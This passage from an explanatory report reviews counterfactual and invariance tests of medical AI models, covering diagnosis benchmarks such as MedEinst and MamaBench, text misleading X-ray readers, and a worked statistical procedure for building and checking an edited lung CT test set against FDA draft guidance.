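The bias trap rate is the share of pairs in which the model repeats its original diagnosis for the changed version, counting only pairs whose original it diagnosed correctly. Out of every 100 pairs, GPT-5 diagnosed the original correctly in about 54. For the changed versions of those 54, it repeated its first diagnosis in 28, gave the new diagnosis in 16 and named some other disease in 10. Its bias trap rate is therefore 28/54, or 52%.

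The table shows this breakdown for some of the 17 models and agent systems in the study, and for the researchers' own system, ECR-Agent. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracy figures.

| Model | Correct on the original | Of those: repeated the first diagnosis (bias trap rate) | Gave the new diagnosis | Gave another diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 51.9% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
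| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 60.9% | 20.5% | 18.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 43.0% | 29.4% | 27.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.2% | 46.1% | 26.8% | 27.1% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (medical) | 45.0% | 66.1% | 15.9% | 18.0% |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 14.9% | 36.7% | 21.4% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 43.5% | 29.5% | 27.1% |
| ECR-Agent, built on Qwen3-32B | 69.5% | 33.8% | 34.8% | 31.4% |

A model can have a low bias trap rate and still miss the new diagnosis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a much lower rate than GPT-5, but the two identified the new diagnosis about equally often; Claude's errors were more varied. Lingshu-7B has the lowest rate of the ordinary models and still got 79% of the changed versions wrong. Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models are more likely to fall into the trap, but this pattern is partly due to weaker models spreading their wrong answers over more diseases.

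ECR-Agent lists the findings that would distinguish the candidate diagnoses and checks the case for each one. It repeated the first diagnosis less often than the model it was built on, but gave the correct new diagnosis only 5 percentage points more often. It had been trained on 853 labelled cases from the same source, which may explain some of its higher accuracy on the original cases.

Solving the original case shows that a model can recognise a collapsed lung, but not that it can recognise an embolism. The changed case is also an atypical embolism, because most of its details still fit a collapsed lung. A model might fail on it because it overlooked the new fact or because it recognises embolisms only from textbook descriptions. Testing the model on a typical embolism would help show which explanation is right.

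In more than 35% of the GPT-5 errors that Chen and colleagues analysed, the decisive fact never appeared in the model's written reasoning, which is some direct evidence that the model overlooked it. In the rest, the fact appeared but the diagnosis was still wrong. Some of those answers may have been reasonable.

### When the first diagnosis is still more likely

A doctor who reads that the young man once had a deep vein thrombosis should consider an embolism more likely. Whether it becomes the most likely diagnosis depends on how common the two diseases are among patients like him.

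The following figures are invented for illustration. Suppose that the lines shared by both versions make a collapsed lung 12 times as likely as an embolism. Among patients who match those lines, suppose that an earlier collapsed lung is 10 times as common in those who now have a collapsed lung as in those with an embolism. Suppose also that an earlier clot is 6 times as common in those with an embolism. By Bayes' rule, the odds are:

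| Version | Odds, collapsed lung to embolism | Probability of a collapsed lung |
|---|---|---|
| Original (earlier collapsed lung) | 12 × 10 to 1 = 120 to 1 | 99% |
| Changed (earlier clot) | 12 to 6 = 2 to 1 | 67% |

The probability of an embolism has risen from about 1% to 33%, high enough for a doctor to order a scan. But a model that must give one diagnosis should still answer "collapsed lung", and MedEinst would count this as falling into the trap. If the earlier clot were 30 times as common in patients with an embolism, the odds of a collapsed lung against an embolism would be 12 to 30, and "embolism" would be the better answer, with a probability of 71%. The edit is the same in both calculations, so the correct answer depends on numbers that the story does not contain.

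The first stage of MedEinst's construction is meant to deal with this problem. If the two diseases were equally likely while the story still mentioned the earlier collapsed lung, replacing that line with the earlier clot should make the embolism much more likely than the other disease. This argument depends on DDXPlus's probabilities, and there are two reasons to doubt them. First, the original story describes a young male smoker who has had a collapsed lung and has a relative who had one too, and few doctors would consider an embolism equally likely. Second, if the two diagnoses were equally likely in every original story, no model could name the recorded one much more than half the time, but ECR-Agent did so in 69.5% of cases. The stories must therefore contain evidence that the probabilities leave out.

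The objection does not justify every repeated answer. Some changed facts may be nearly conclusive, and a model that does not use the new fact has made a mistake even if its diagnosis happens to be the more likely one. Recording the probability the model gives each disease could show whether the original diagnosis fell from 99% to 67% or did not change.

### Pairs written by clinicians

Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues (2026), in *MamaBench*, took a different approach, with cases written entirely by a three-member medical team. The 217 pairs cover 371 conditions in pregnancy, gynaecology and childhood. Patients or parents tell the stories in their own words, such as a mother whose ten-day-old baby refuses to eat. The team changed as few details as possible to alter the diagnosis, in five ways:

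- replacing a symptom
- making the illness more severe
- changing a risk factor
- changing the timing
- adding a second illness

Claude Opus 4.5 graded the answers. It accepted different names for the same disease but graded strictly on details that would change the treatment, so an answer that named the right disease but missed its severity could fail.

MamaBench also reports a "bias trap rate", but its version counts every wrong answer on the changed case, not just repeats of the first diagnosis. By this formula, GPT-5's rate on MedEinst would be 71% instead of 52%.

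| Model | Correct on the original | Of those: wrong on the changed version | Correct on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.0% | 25.8% | 60.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.4% | 25.6% | 57.6% |
| Nemotron 120B | 72.4% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.0% | 40.0% | 45.6% |
| GLM-5 | 54.8% | 50.4% | 27.2% |
| GPT-4o with a reference search | 77.4% | 39.9% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the researchers' search method | 81.6% | 20.3% | 65.0% |

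An ordinary search for reference material finds nearly the same passages for both versions of a case because the two texts are similar. The researchers' method extracts the facts from the story, runs extra searches for any that the first results do not cover, and tells the model how to weigh the facts. With this method, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on about 36 changed versions instead of 46. The improvement is only about ten pairs, so some of it could be due to chance.

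Adewuyi and colleagues' detailed results for GPT-4o do not support their interpretation of the failures as a sign that models stick to their first diagnosis. With the new search method, GPT-4o solved the changed version in 107 of the 167 pairs whose original it had solved (64%) and in 32 of the 50 whose original it had got wrong (also 64%), so success on the original made no difference. The changed cases were harder for GPT-4o, which solved 77% of the originals. To show that a model had stuck to its first diagnosis, the researchers would have to count how often its wrong answer repeated that diagnosis, as Chen and colleagues did.

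For the same reason, the gap between accuracy on the originals and accuracy on both versions is weak evidence. If a model is right on 77% of one set of cases and 64% of another, and its results on the two sets are independent, it will be right on both members of a pair about 49% of the time, which is close to GPT-4o's 49.3%.

Generated pairs are easy to produce, so MedEinst has about 25 times as many as MamaBench. Its edits are confined to one sentence. Clinicians can change details missing from a list of typical findings, such as the order in which symptoms appeared, but they produce far fewer cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6's 25.8% on MamaBench has a 95% confidence interval from about 20% to 33%. Both collections depend on their writers' view of which diagnosis is correct.

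Scores are much better on MamaBench than on MedEinst, but this does not show that newer models have overcome the problem, because no model was tested on both. GPT-4o is older than GPT-5, yet with a reference search it solved 77% of MamaBench's original cases, while GPT-5 solved 54% of MedEinst's. MedEinst's cases are therefore probably harder or more ambiguous. The newest models in either set of results, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are older than most of those in the erased-lesion test.

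### Asking models to write the pairs

Writing a good pair requires knowing which fact would change the diagnosis. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) tested whether models can identify that fact. They gave six models 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. After answering each question, the model had to make the smallest realistic change to the case that would make a specified different option correct, then answer the new version. An attempt was valid if the model switched to the specified option and the change was plausible and small.

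Only 228 of the 900 attempts (25.3%) were valid. MedGemma-27B succeeded in 63.3% of its attempts, and no other model exceeded 25.3%. A distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 81.6% of the original questions correctly but wrote valid changes for only 10.0%.

MedGemma made a valid change to a question about the first dose of heparin, a drug that prevents clotting. The dose depends on body weight, so when MedGemma raised the patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg, the correct dose doubled from 1,500 to 3,000 units. GPT-4o mini failed with a question that asked which biopsy finding was most specific to a patient's Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel. It changed the patient from a man to a woman, which did not change the answer.

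| Reason for failure | Attempts |
|---|---|
| The change did not alter the answer | 385 |
| The model changed too much of the case | 175 |
| The model stated the new answer without changing the facts | 104 |
| The software could not read the output | 8 |

The task was sometimes unfair because the researchers always specified the first option that differed from the model's answer, even if no small change could make it correct. In the Crohn's question, making another biopsy finding the most specific one would probably require giving the patient a different disease, with different scan results and symptoms. The checks were also weak. The model that wrote each change supplied the new answer, and GPT-4o mini, one of the six models, judged most of the changes, with no review by a clinician.

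The result still matters for benchmarks that use models to write their cases. Chen and colleagues reduced the risk by taking the replacement facts from a medical knowledge base and having several other models check the cases.

### Changing the wording and keeping the disease

An invariance pair in text keeps the medical facts the same but changes how the patient describes them or who the patient is. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, made nine such changes to patients' messages. They swapped or removed the patient's gender, made the tone uncertain or dramatic, added exclamation marks, typing errors or extra spaces, and put the text entirely in lower case or capitals.

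Four models, including GPT-4, advised the patients whether to manage the problem at home, see a clinician or have a test. After subtracting how much the advice varied when the message stayed the same, the researchers found that the changes altered the advice about managing at home 7.3% of the time on average. Dramatic language had the largest effect, at 12.9%. The models also made about 7% more errors for women than for men after the researchers added extra spaces.

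In a separate test on 1,333 written cases, the same models' diagnostic accuracy fell by 7.7 points when the patient's gender was changed and by 8.0 points when the text was put in capitals. Capitals carry no information about the patient, so the similar drops suggest that the models are sensitive to changes in general, which is also how Gourabathina and colleagues interpret their results.

Rewriting a message may slightly change its medical facts. A language model made the changes of tone, and a patient who describes pain more dramatically may seem to have worse pain. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested physicians as well as five models on original and altered cases. No physician saw two versions of the same case. On the originals, GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority advice 91.7% of the time, compared with 90.5% for individual physicians.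 Dramatic wording lowered GPT-4o's agreement by 10.1 percentage points, a much larger drop than the physicians'.

The researchers then kept only the cases in which the majority of physicians gave the same advice for both versions. Averaged over the four changes of gender and tone, accuracy on these cases fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o, 1.3 for MedGemma-27B and 13.0 for Qwen2.5-32B. The physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, but the comparison is unfair because the researchers had chosen cases on which the physicians' advice was stable. The drops still show that the models changed their advice where most physicians saw no reason to. These results are weak evidence of how current models diagnose, because they concern advice about care and the models tested are old.

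Purkayastha and colleagues tested the effect of race and sex by adding a sentence that stated them to the start of each exam question. The answer changed in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons (20.3%). Some of these changes may be random, because the models ran at a setting that allows their answers to vary. Others may come from faulty edits. The added sentence often described a 45-year-old regardless of the case that followed, so one question described its patient in a single sentence as both a 45-year-old white man and a 25-year-old woman. In such cases, a changed answer may be a reaction to the contradiction rather than to the patient's race.

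### Misleading text beside an X-ray

Text can mislead a model about an X-ray. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) asked models whether each of 1,000 chest X-rays was abnormal. Half were normal and half showed one of five abnormalities. The researchers then replaced either the text or the image with that of a patient with the opposite label, and kept the original label as the correct answer in both cases.

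| Input | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Matching image and text | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Text from a patient with the opposite label | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Image from a patient with the opposite label | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Text only | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Image only | 0.67 | 0.68 |

A program that ignored the X-ray and answered from the text with 83% accuracy would score 0.17 after the text was swapped. Both models therefore behaved almost as if they had no image, although they could read the images well enough to do better than guessing.

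Following the text can be reasonable for a model that reads X-rays this poorly. Suppose the text points to the right answer 83% of the time, the model's reading of the image is right 67% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. When the two conflict, the text gives odds of about 4.9 to 1 (83 to 17) for its answer and the image gives odds of about 2 to 1 (67 to 33) for the opposite answer, so the text is right about 71% of the time. The swapped text in this test was always wrong, but the model had no way to detect that.

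The labels also favour the text. Restrepo and colleagues describe the text both as clinical history and as the radiologist's report, and software had extracted the labels from such reports. If the text included the radiologist's findings, it nearly stated the answer. A model that follows it repeats the radiologist's opinion, much as a sepsis alarm can follow the doctors' suspicion in the record. This is useful when the radiologist is right, but the model would also repeat the radiologist's mistakes, where a second opinion matters most.

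The models' response to instructions is harder to defend, because the results hardly changed when the researchers told them to give the image priority over the text. Irrelevant text had much less effect on the two strongest models. When the researchers added five earlier reports, most of them about other parts of the body, accuracy fell only from 0.86 to 0.84 for GPT-5 and from 0.86 to 0.85 for Gemini 3 Pro, but from 0.79 to 0.66 for LLaVA 1.5, an older open model.

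## How to design and check a test set

Several of the tests described so far are hard to interpret because of choices their designers made before running a model. For example, if nobody checks the image after a lesion is erased, a wrong answer may be due to an editing error. The procedure below works through these choices for an invented program that reads a chest CT scan (a stack of cross-sectional X-ray images) and reports whether lung cancer is present.

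### Stating the claim

"The program detects lung cancer" is too vague to test. The tester replaces it with three claims that a result could contradict:

- The program stops reporting signs of cancer when a cancerous nodule, a small rounded lump in the lung, disappears from the scan.
- It gives higher scores to cancerous nodules than to benign nodules that look similar.
- Its answer does not depend on a chemotherapy port, a small device under the skin of the chest through which patients receive drugs.

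The port is a suspected shortcut because most people who have one already have a cancer diagnosis.

Erasing a nodule from a scan can test a claim about what the scan shows, but not one about what is in the tissue, because the patient still has cancer. The tester also includes only patients with a single nodule, since a second nodule would still be a sign of cancer after the first was erased.

### Choosing cases and reference standards

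| Group | Cases | Source | Reference standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, visible | 100 cancerous nodules | Real scans | Biopsy or surgery |
| No cancer, similar signs | 100 benign nodules, such as scars from old infections | Real scans | Biopsy, or no growth in two years |
| No cancer, no signs | 100 clear scans | Real scans | No lung cancer within two years |
| Cancer, not visible | 30 scans taken before a diagnosis | Real scans | Later biopsy, and radiologists who find nothing on the earlier scan |
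| Sign removed | The 100 cancerous nodules, erased | Edited scans | Radiologists who no longer see the nodule |
| Sign of known size | Nodules from 4 to 12 mm | Simulated scans | The settings of the simulation |

The benign nodules have to be real, because an editor can draw only the differences between benign and cancerous nodules that people already know. Including nodules that doctors followed without a biopsy keeps the group from consisting only of lesions that had worried a radiologist. The tester compares the average score of scans with invisible cancers to that of the clear scans, and does not count each missed cancer as an error. The simulated nodules are optional and show how small a nodule the program can find.

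Ports and scanner models should be equally common among the cancerous and benign nodules. Whether to match on size is harder to decide, because large nodules are more often cancerous and a program may rightly use size as evidence. Matching the two groups on size tests whether the program uses anything else, and the tester can report results with and without matching.

The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends that manufacturers describe how uncertain the reference standard is and how they handle unclear or missing results from it. If clinicians supply the standard, manufacturers should also report how many there were, their qualifications, what they saw, and how much they disagreed.

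### Building the pairs

The tester makes two edited copies of each scan that shows a cancerous nodule. One copy has the nodule erased, and the other, the control, keeps the nodule but has a matched edit elsewhere in the lung. The two copies form a label-changing pair.

Testing the effect of the port requires invariance pairs, in which the port changes but the correct diagnosis does not. The tester adds ports to clear scans as well as to scans that show cancer, because a program that reports cancer whenever a port is present would still be right on the cancer scans. In the matched control edit, the same software refills the same patch of the chest wall with ordinary skin and fat. If the program reports cancer more often on the version with the port, the port is the likely reason.

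### Fixing the score and the number of pairs

Before running the program, the tester writes down the cut-off for a positive answer, how referrals will be handled, the main measure and the pass mark. Choosing any of these afterwards would let the tester pick whichever version makes the program look best. In the draft guidance, the FDA recommends comparing a confidence limit with a goal set in advance, because a single estimate does not account for chance.

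Suppose a program passes if the 95% confidence interval for its paired discrimination score lies entirely above 0.60. In a test of 80 label-changing pairs, it answers "absent" only on the erased scan in 64 pairs, only on the control edit in 4, and gives the same answer to both in 12. Its score is (64 − 4)/80 = 0.75, with an interval from about 0.63 to 0.87, so it passes. With the same proportions in 40 pairs, the interval would start at about 0.58 and the program would fail.

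For the ports, the tester wants to know whether errors are more common on one member of the pair. McNemar's test answers this by using only the pairs in which the program gets exactly one member wrong. Suppose it raises a false alarm only on the version with the port in a share a = 0.30 of pairs, and only on the control edit in a share b = 0.10. The usual approximation for the number of pairs is:

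n = [1.96√(a + b) + 0.842√(a + b − (a − b)²)]² / (a − b)²

Here 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and 0.842 to an 80% chance (the power) of finding the difference if it exists. The result is (1.240 + 0.505)² / 0.04 = 76.1, so the test needs 77 pairs. About 23 should have an error only with the port and about 8 only with the control edit.

Detecting a smaller difference takes many more pairs. If the shares were 20% and 10%, the formula would give 234 pairs. The tester also has to allow for failed edits. If the specialists reject a fifth of them, the tester needs 97 scans to get 77 pairs, so the 100 clear scans in the table are barely enough.

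### Several images of one patient

These calculations assume that each pair comes from a different patient. Images of one patient show the same anatomy and disease and often come from the same scanner, so a program that fails on one is likely to fail on the others.

Suppose the 77 pairs came from 11 patients with seven scans each, and the correlation between results from the same patient was 0.5. The variance of the average would then be 1 + (7 − 1) × 0.5 = 4 times as large as for independent pairs, so the 77 pairs would give about as much information as 19 independent ones. Neighbouring slices of one CT scan, or copies of one scan with the port drawn in five positions, add even less information than separate scans of the same patient.

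The FDA warns in the draft that ignoring such correlations can make confidence intervals too narrow, and mentions the bootstrap as one remedy. To use it, the tester draws patients at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and recomputes the score on all the images of each patient drawn. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the score would vary with a different group of patients.

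### Asking specialists about the edits

Radiologists should view erased scans, control edits and untouched scans in random order, without labels, and say whether each one shows a suspicious nodule and whether it has been edited. If they still see the nodule in an erased scan, the program may be correct in reporting it. If the nodule is gone but they can see the edit, the program might detect the edit too, and interpreting the result then depends on whether the control edits are equally noticeable.

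In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals*, Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025) used a diffusion model to edit retinal photographs, adding or removing signs of diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers saw three photographs at a time, two real and one edited, and had up to 20 seconds to pick the edited one. They were right 36.3% of the time, and guessing would give 33.3%. With edits made by an older method, the ophthalmologists were right 90.4% of the time and the AI researchers 80.6%. Without this comparison, the low figure could have meant that the readers were careless.

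The 95% confidence interval for the 36.3% is 31.7% to 41.1%. It is probably too narrow, because the calculation assumes that the 400 answers are independent, when they came from ten people who each judged the same 40 edited photographs.

In a second test, five ophthalmologists judged whether 20 real and 20 edited photographs showed retinopathy serious enough for a referral. They gave the expected answer for 81% of the real photographs and 78% of the edited ones. These figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because the researchers had selected edits that most readers in the first test had taken for real, and the confidence interval allows for an accuracy on edited photographs as low as about 64%. For a test set, specialists should read all the edits or a random sample.

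Ilanchezian and colleagues also edited cross-sectional scans of the retina, but less convincingly. Ophthalmologists picked out 66.7% of the scans from which the software had removed a disease. The researchers suggest that the software filled the cavities left by severe disease without restoring the retina's normal thickness. Erasing a lung nodule could leave a similar clue, such as a fold where the nodule had pulled the lining of the lung inwards.

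The strength of the edit is a compromise. As the researchers allowed larger changes to the photographs, the share of erasures that their classifier still called diseased fell from 27% to 6%, but the largest changes distorted the blood vessels. Before choosing photographs for the readers, they also discarded edits that had not changed the classifier's answer. This filter is reasonable in a study of the editor, but in a test of the classifier it would remove exactly the cases that the classifier had failed.

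### A pass mark for erasures

Suppose the tester will accept the erasures only if the 95% confidence interval for their failure rate stays below 10%. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that all 36 erasures in a sample succeed is (1 − p)³⁶. The upper limit of the exact two-sided interval is the value of p that makes this chance 2.5%:

1 − 0.025^(1/36) = 0.097

If specialists see the nodule in 0 of 36 erasures, the upper limit is 9.7%. With 35 erasures it would be just over 10%, so 36 is the smallest sample that can pass, and at that size a single failure is too many. A larger sample gives a good editor a better chance of passing. The last column of the table assumes a true failure rate of 2%.

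| Erasures read | Failures allowed | Chance that the editor passes |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0 | 48% |
| 54 | 1 | 71% |
| 70 | 2 | 83% |
| 85 | 3 | 91% |

Specialists sometimes report findings on images that have none, as they did on 5 of 36 unedited, lesion-free images in the erased-lesion test by Gurram and colleagues. At that rate, a set of 36 perfectly erased images would pass a rule that allows no failures only about once in 200 attempts. The lung test can largely avoid this problem by asking the radiologists to mark each nodule they see and counting only the marks inside the erased region.

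The tester should exclude failed erasures before seeing the program's answers, and report how many there were. Large nodules that pull on the surrounding tissue are probably the hardest to erase, so the remaining pairs may contain mostly small nodules. The FDA describes a similar risk with software that discards poor-quality images, because some of those images may be difficult cases. It recommends a worst-case calculation that counts every discarded image as an error.

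### Checking the edits with software

A network may detect traces of editing that radiologists overlook. To check for these, the tester trains an edit detector on other patients' scans to distinguish control edits from unedited scans. An AUC near 0.5 means this detector found no usable trace, though another might. A high AUC does not invalidate the test, because both scans in the label-changing pair were processed with the same software.

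Traces that differ between the two members of a pair would be a more serious problem. To check for this, the tester can crop each scan to the filled region and train a second detector to tell fills that replaced a nodule from fills that replaced ordinary lung. If the detector succeeds, either part of the nodule remains or the software fills the two places differently, so the control edit no longer cancels out the effect of editing.

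Remaking some of the pairs with a second editing tool shows whether the result depends on the first tool. If a tool redraws the whole scan, the soundness checks for image generators also apply. The tester should compare the scores within each pair, because answers on the erased images alone can mislead, as they did for Gemini 4 Argon in the erased-lesion test.

### Keeping test edits out of training

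Developers may train a program on edited scans to make it rely on the nodule. If the test scans are edited with the same tool, the program can score well by recognising the traces that tool leaves. MedScope-4B, which Gurram and colleagues had trained on erased lesions, scored lower when they switched editing tools. Testing with a different tool better shows what the program has learned about nodules.

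The test set should also use different patients from the training set, because a program trained on one version of a scan may recognise the anatomy in another. In its draft guidance, the FDA recommends keeping test data away from the developers and generally taking it from hospitals that supplied no training data. Once developers have adjusted the program in response to a test result, they need a new test set.

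Some pairs should contain only unedited images. For lung cancer, these could be two scans of the same patient, one taken before the nodule appeared and one after. Such pairs help detect a program that has improved only on edited images, as MedScope-4B had.

### What regulators and reporting standards ask for

In the draft, the FDA asks manufacturers to explain how they generated any synthetic data and why the data suit their purpose. It describes synthetic data as containing no real information about individuals, which applies to a simulated chest but not to a real patient's scan with the nodule erased. It also recommends processing test data only in ways that match the data the model will receive in use. Edited scans would therefore fit better in a supplementary test than in the main accuracy study.

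The draft gives more detail about subgroups, recommending that manufacturers plan separate analyses by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease variables, hospital, equipment and other relevant confounding factors. These groups need enough patients for a statistically significant result only if the manufacturer makes a specific claim about them. The FDA gives the example of a ruler that appears in photographs of melanoma, and warns that such a shortcut is hard to find when the test data contain it too. Comparing patients with and without a port would fit this plan, but because it compares different patients, it would be an audit rather than a counterfactual test.

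The data and validation recommendations in the FDA's draft guidance on AI do not call for counterfactual pairs. The closest they come is a passage on whether a model's output stays stable when an image is rotated, brightened or made noisier, which resembles an invariance test. The guidance is not binding. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that it was still a draft in October 2026 and that the agency had made finishing it a priority for the coming year.

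In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on vision-language models and other generative systems, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The agency's page for the paper states that it is not guidance and sets no expectations about evidence. The consultancy Innolitics lists ten proposed areas of testing in its summary, *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). One covers repeated runs, paraphrased questions and changes in the order of the input, which are close to invariance pairs. Another covers subgroups. The summary does not describe any of the ten as a test that removes the decisive finding to see whether the answer changes.

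STARD 2015, the reporting checklist for diagnostic studies, covers the reference standard, the planned sample size and any analysis of how accuracy varies, but has no item on counterfactual pairs. Innani and colleagues describe a panel of 37 experts, convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology, on programs that predict tumour markers. The panel classed a sound reference standard, good performance and results that hold up in new settings as essential, but a program's ability to explain its answers only as recommended. Innani and colleagues regard explanations as especially valuable for high-stakes decisions. They also distinguish whether changing a highlighted feature changes the prediction, which is the only part counterfactual pairs test, from whether the feature makes sense to a pathologist.
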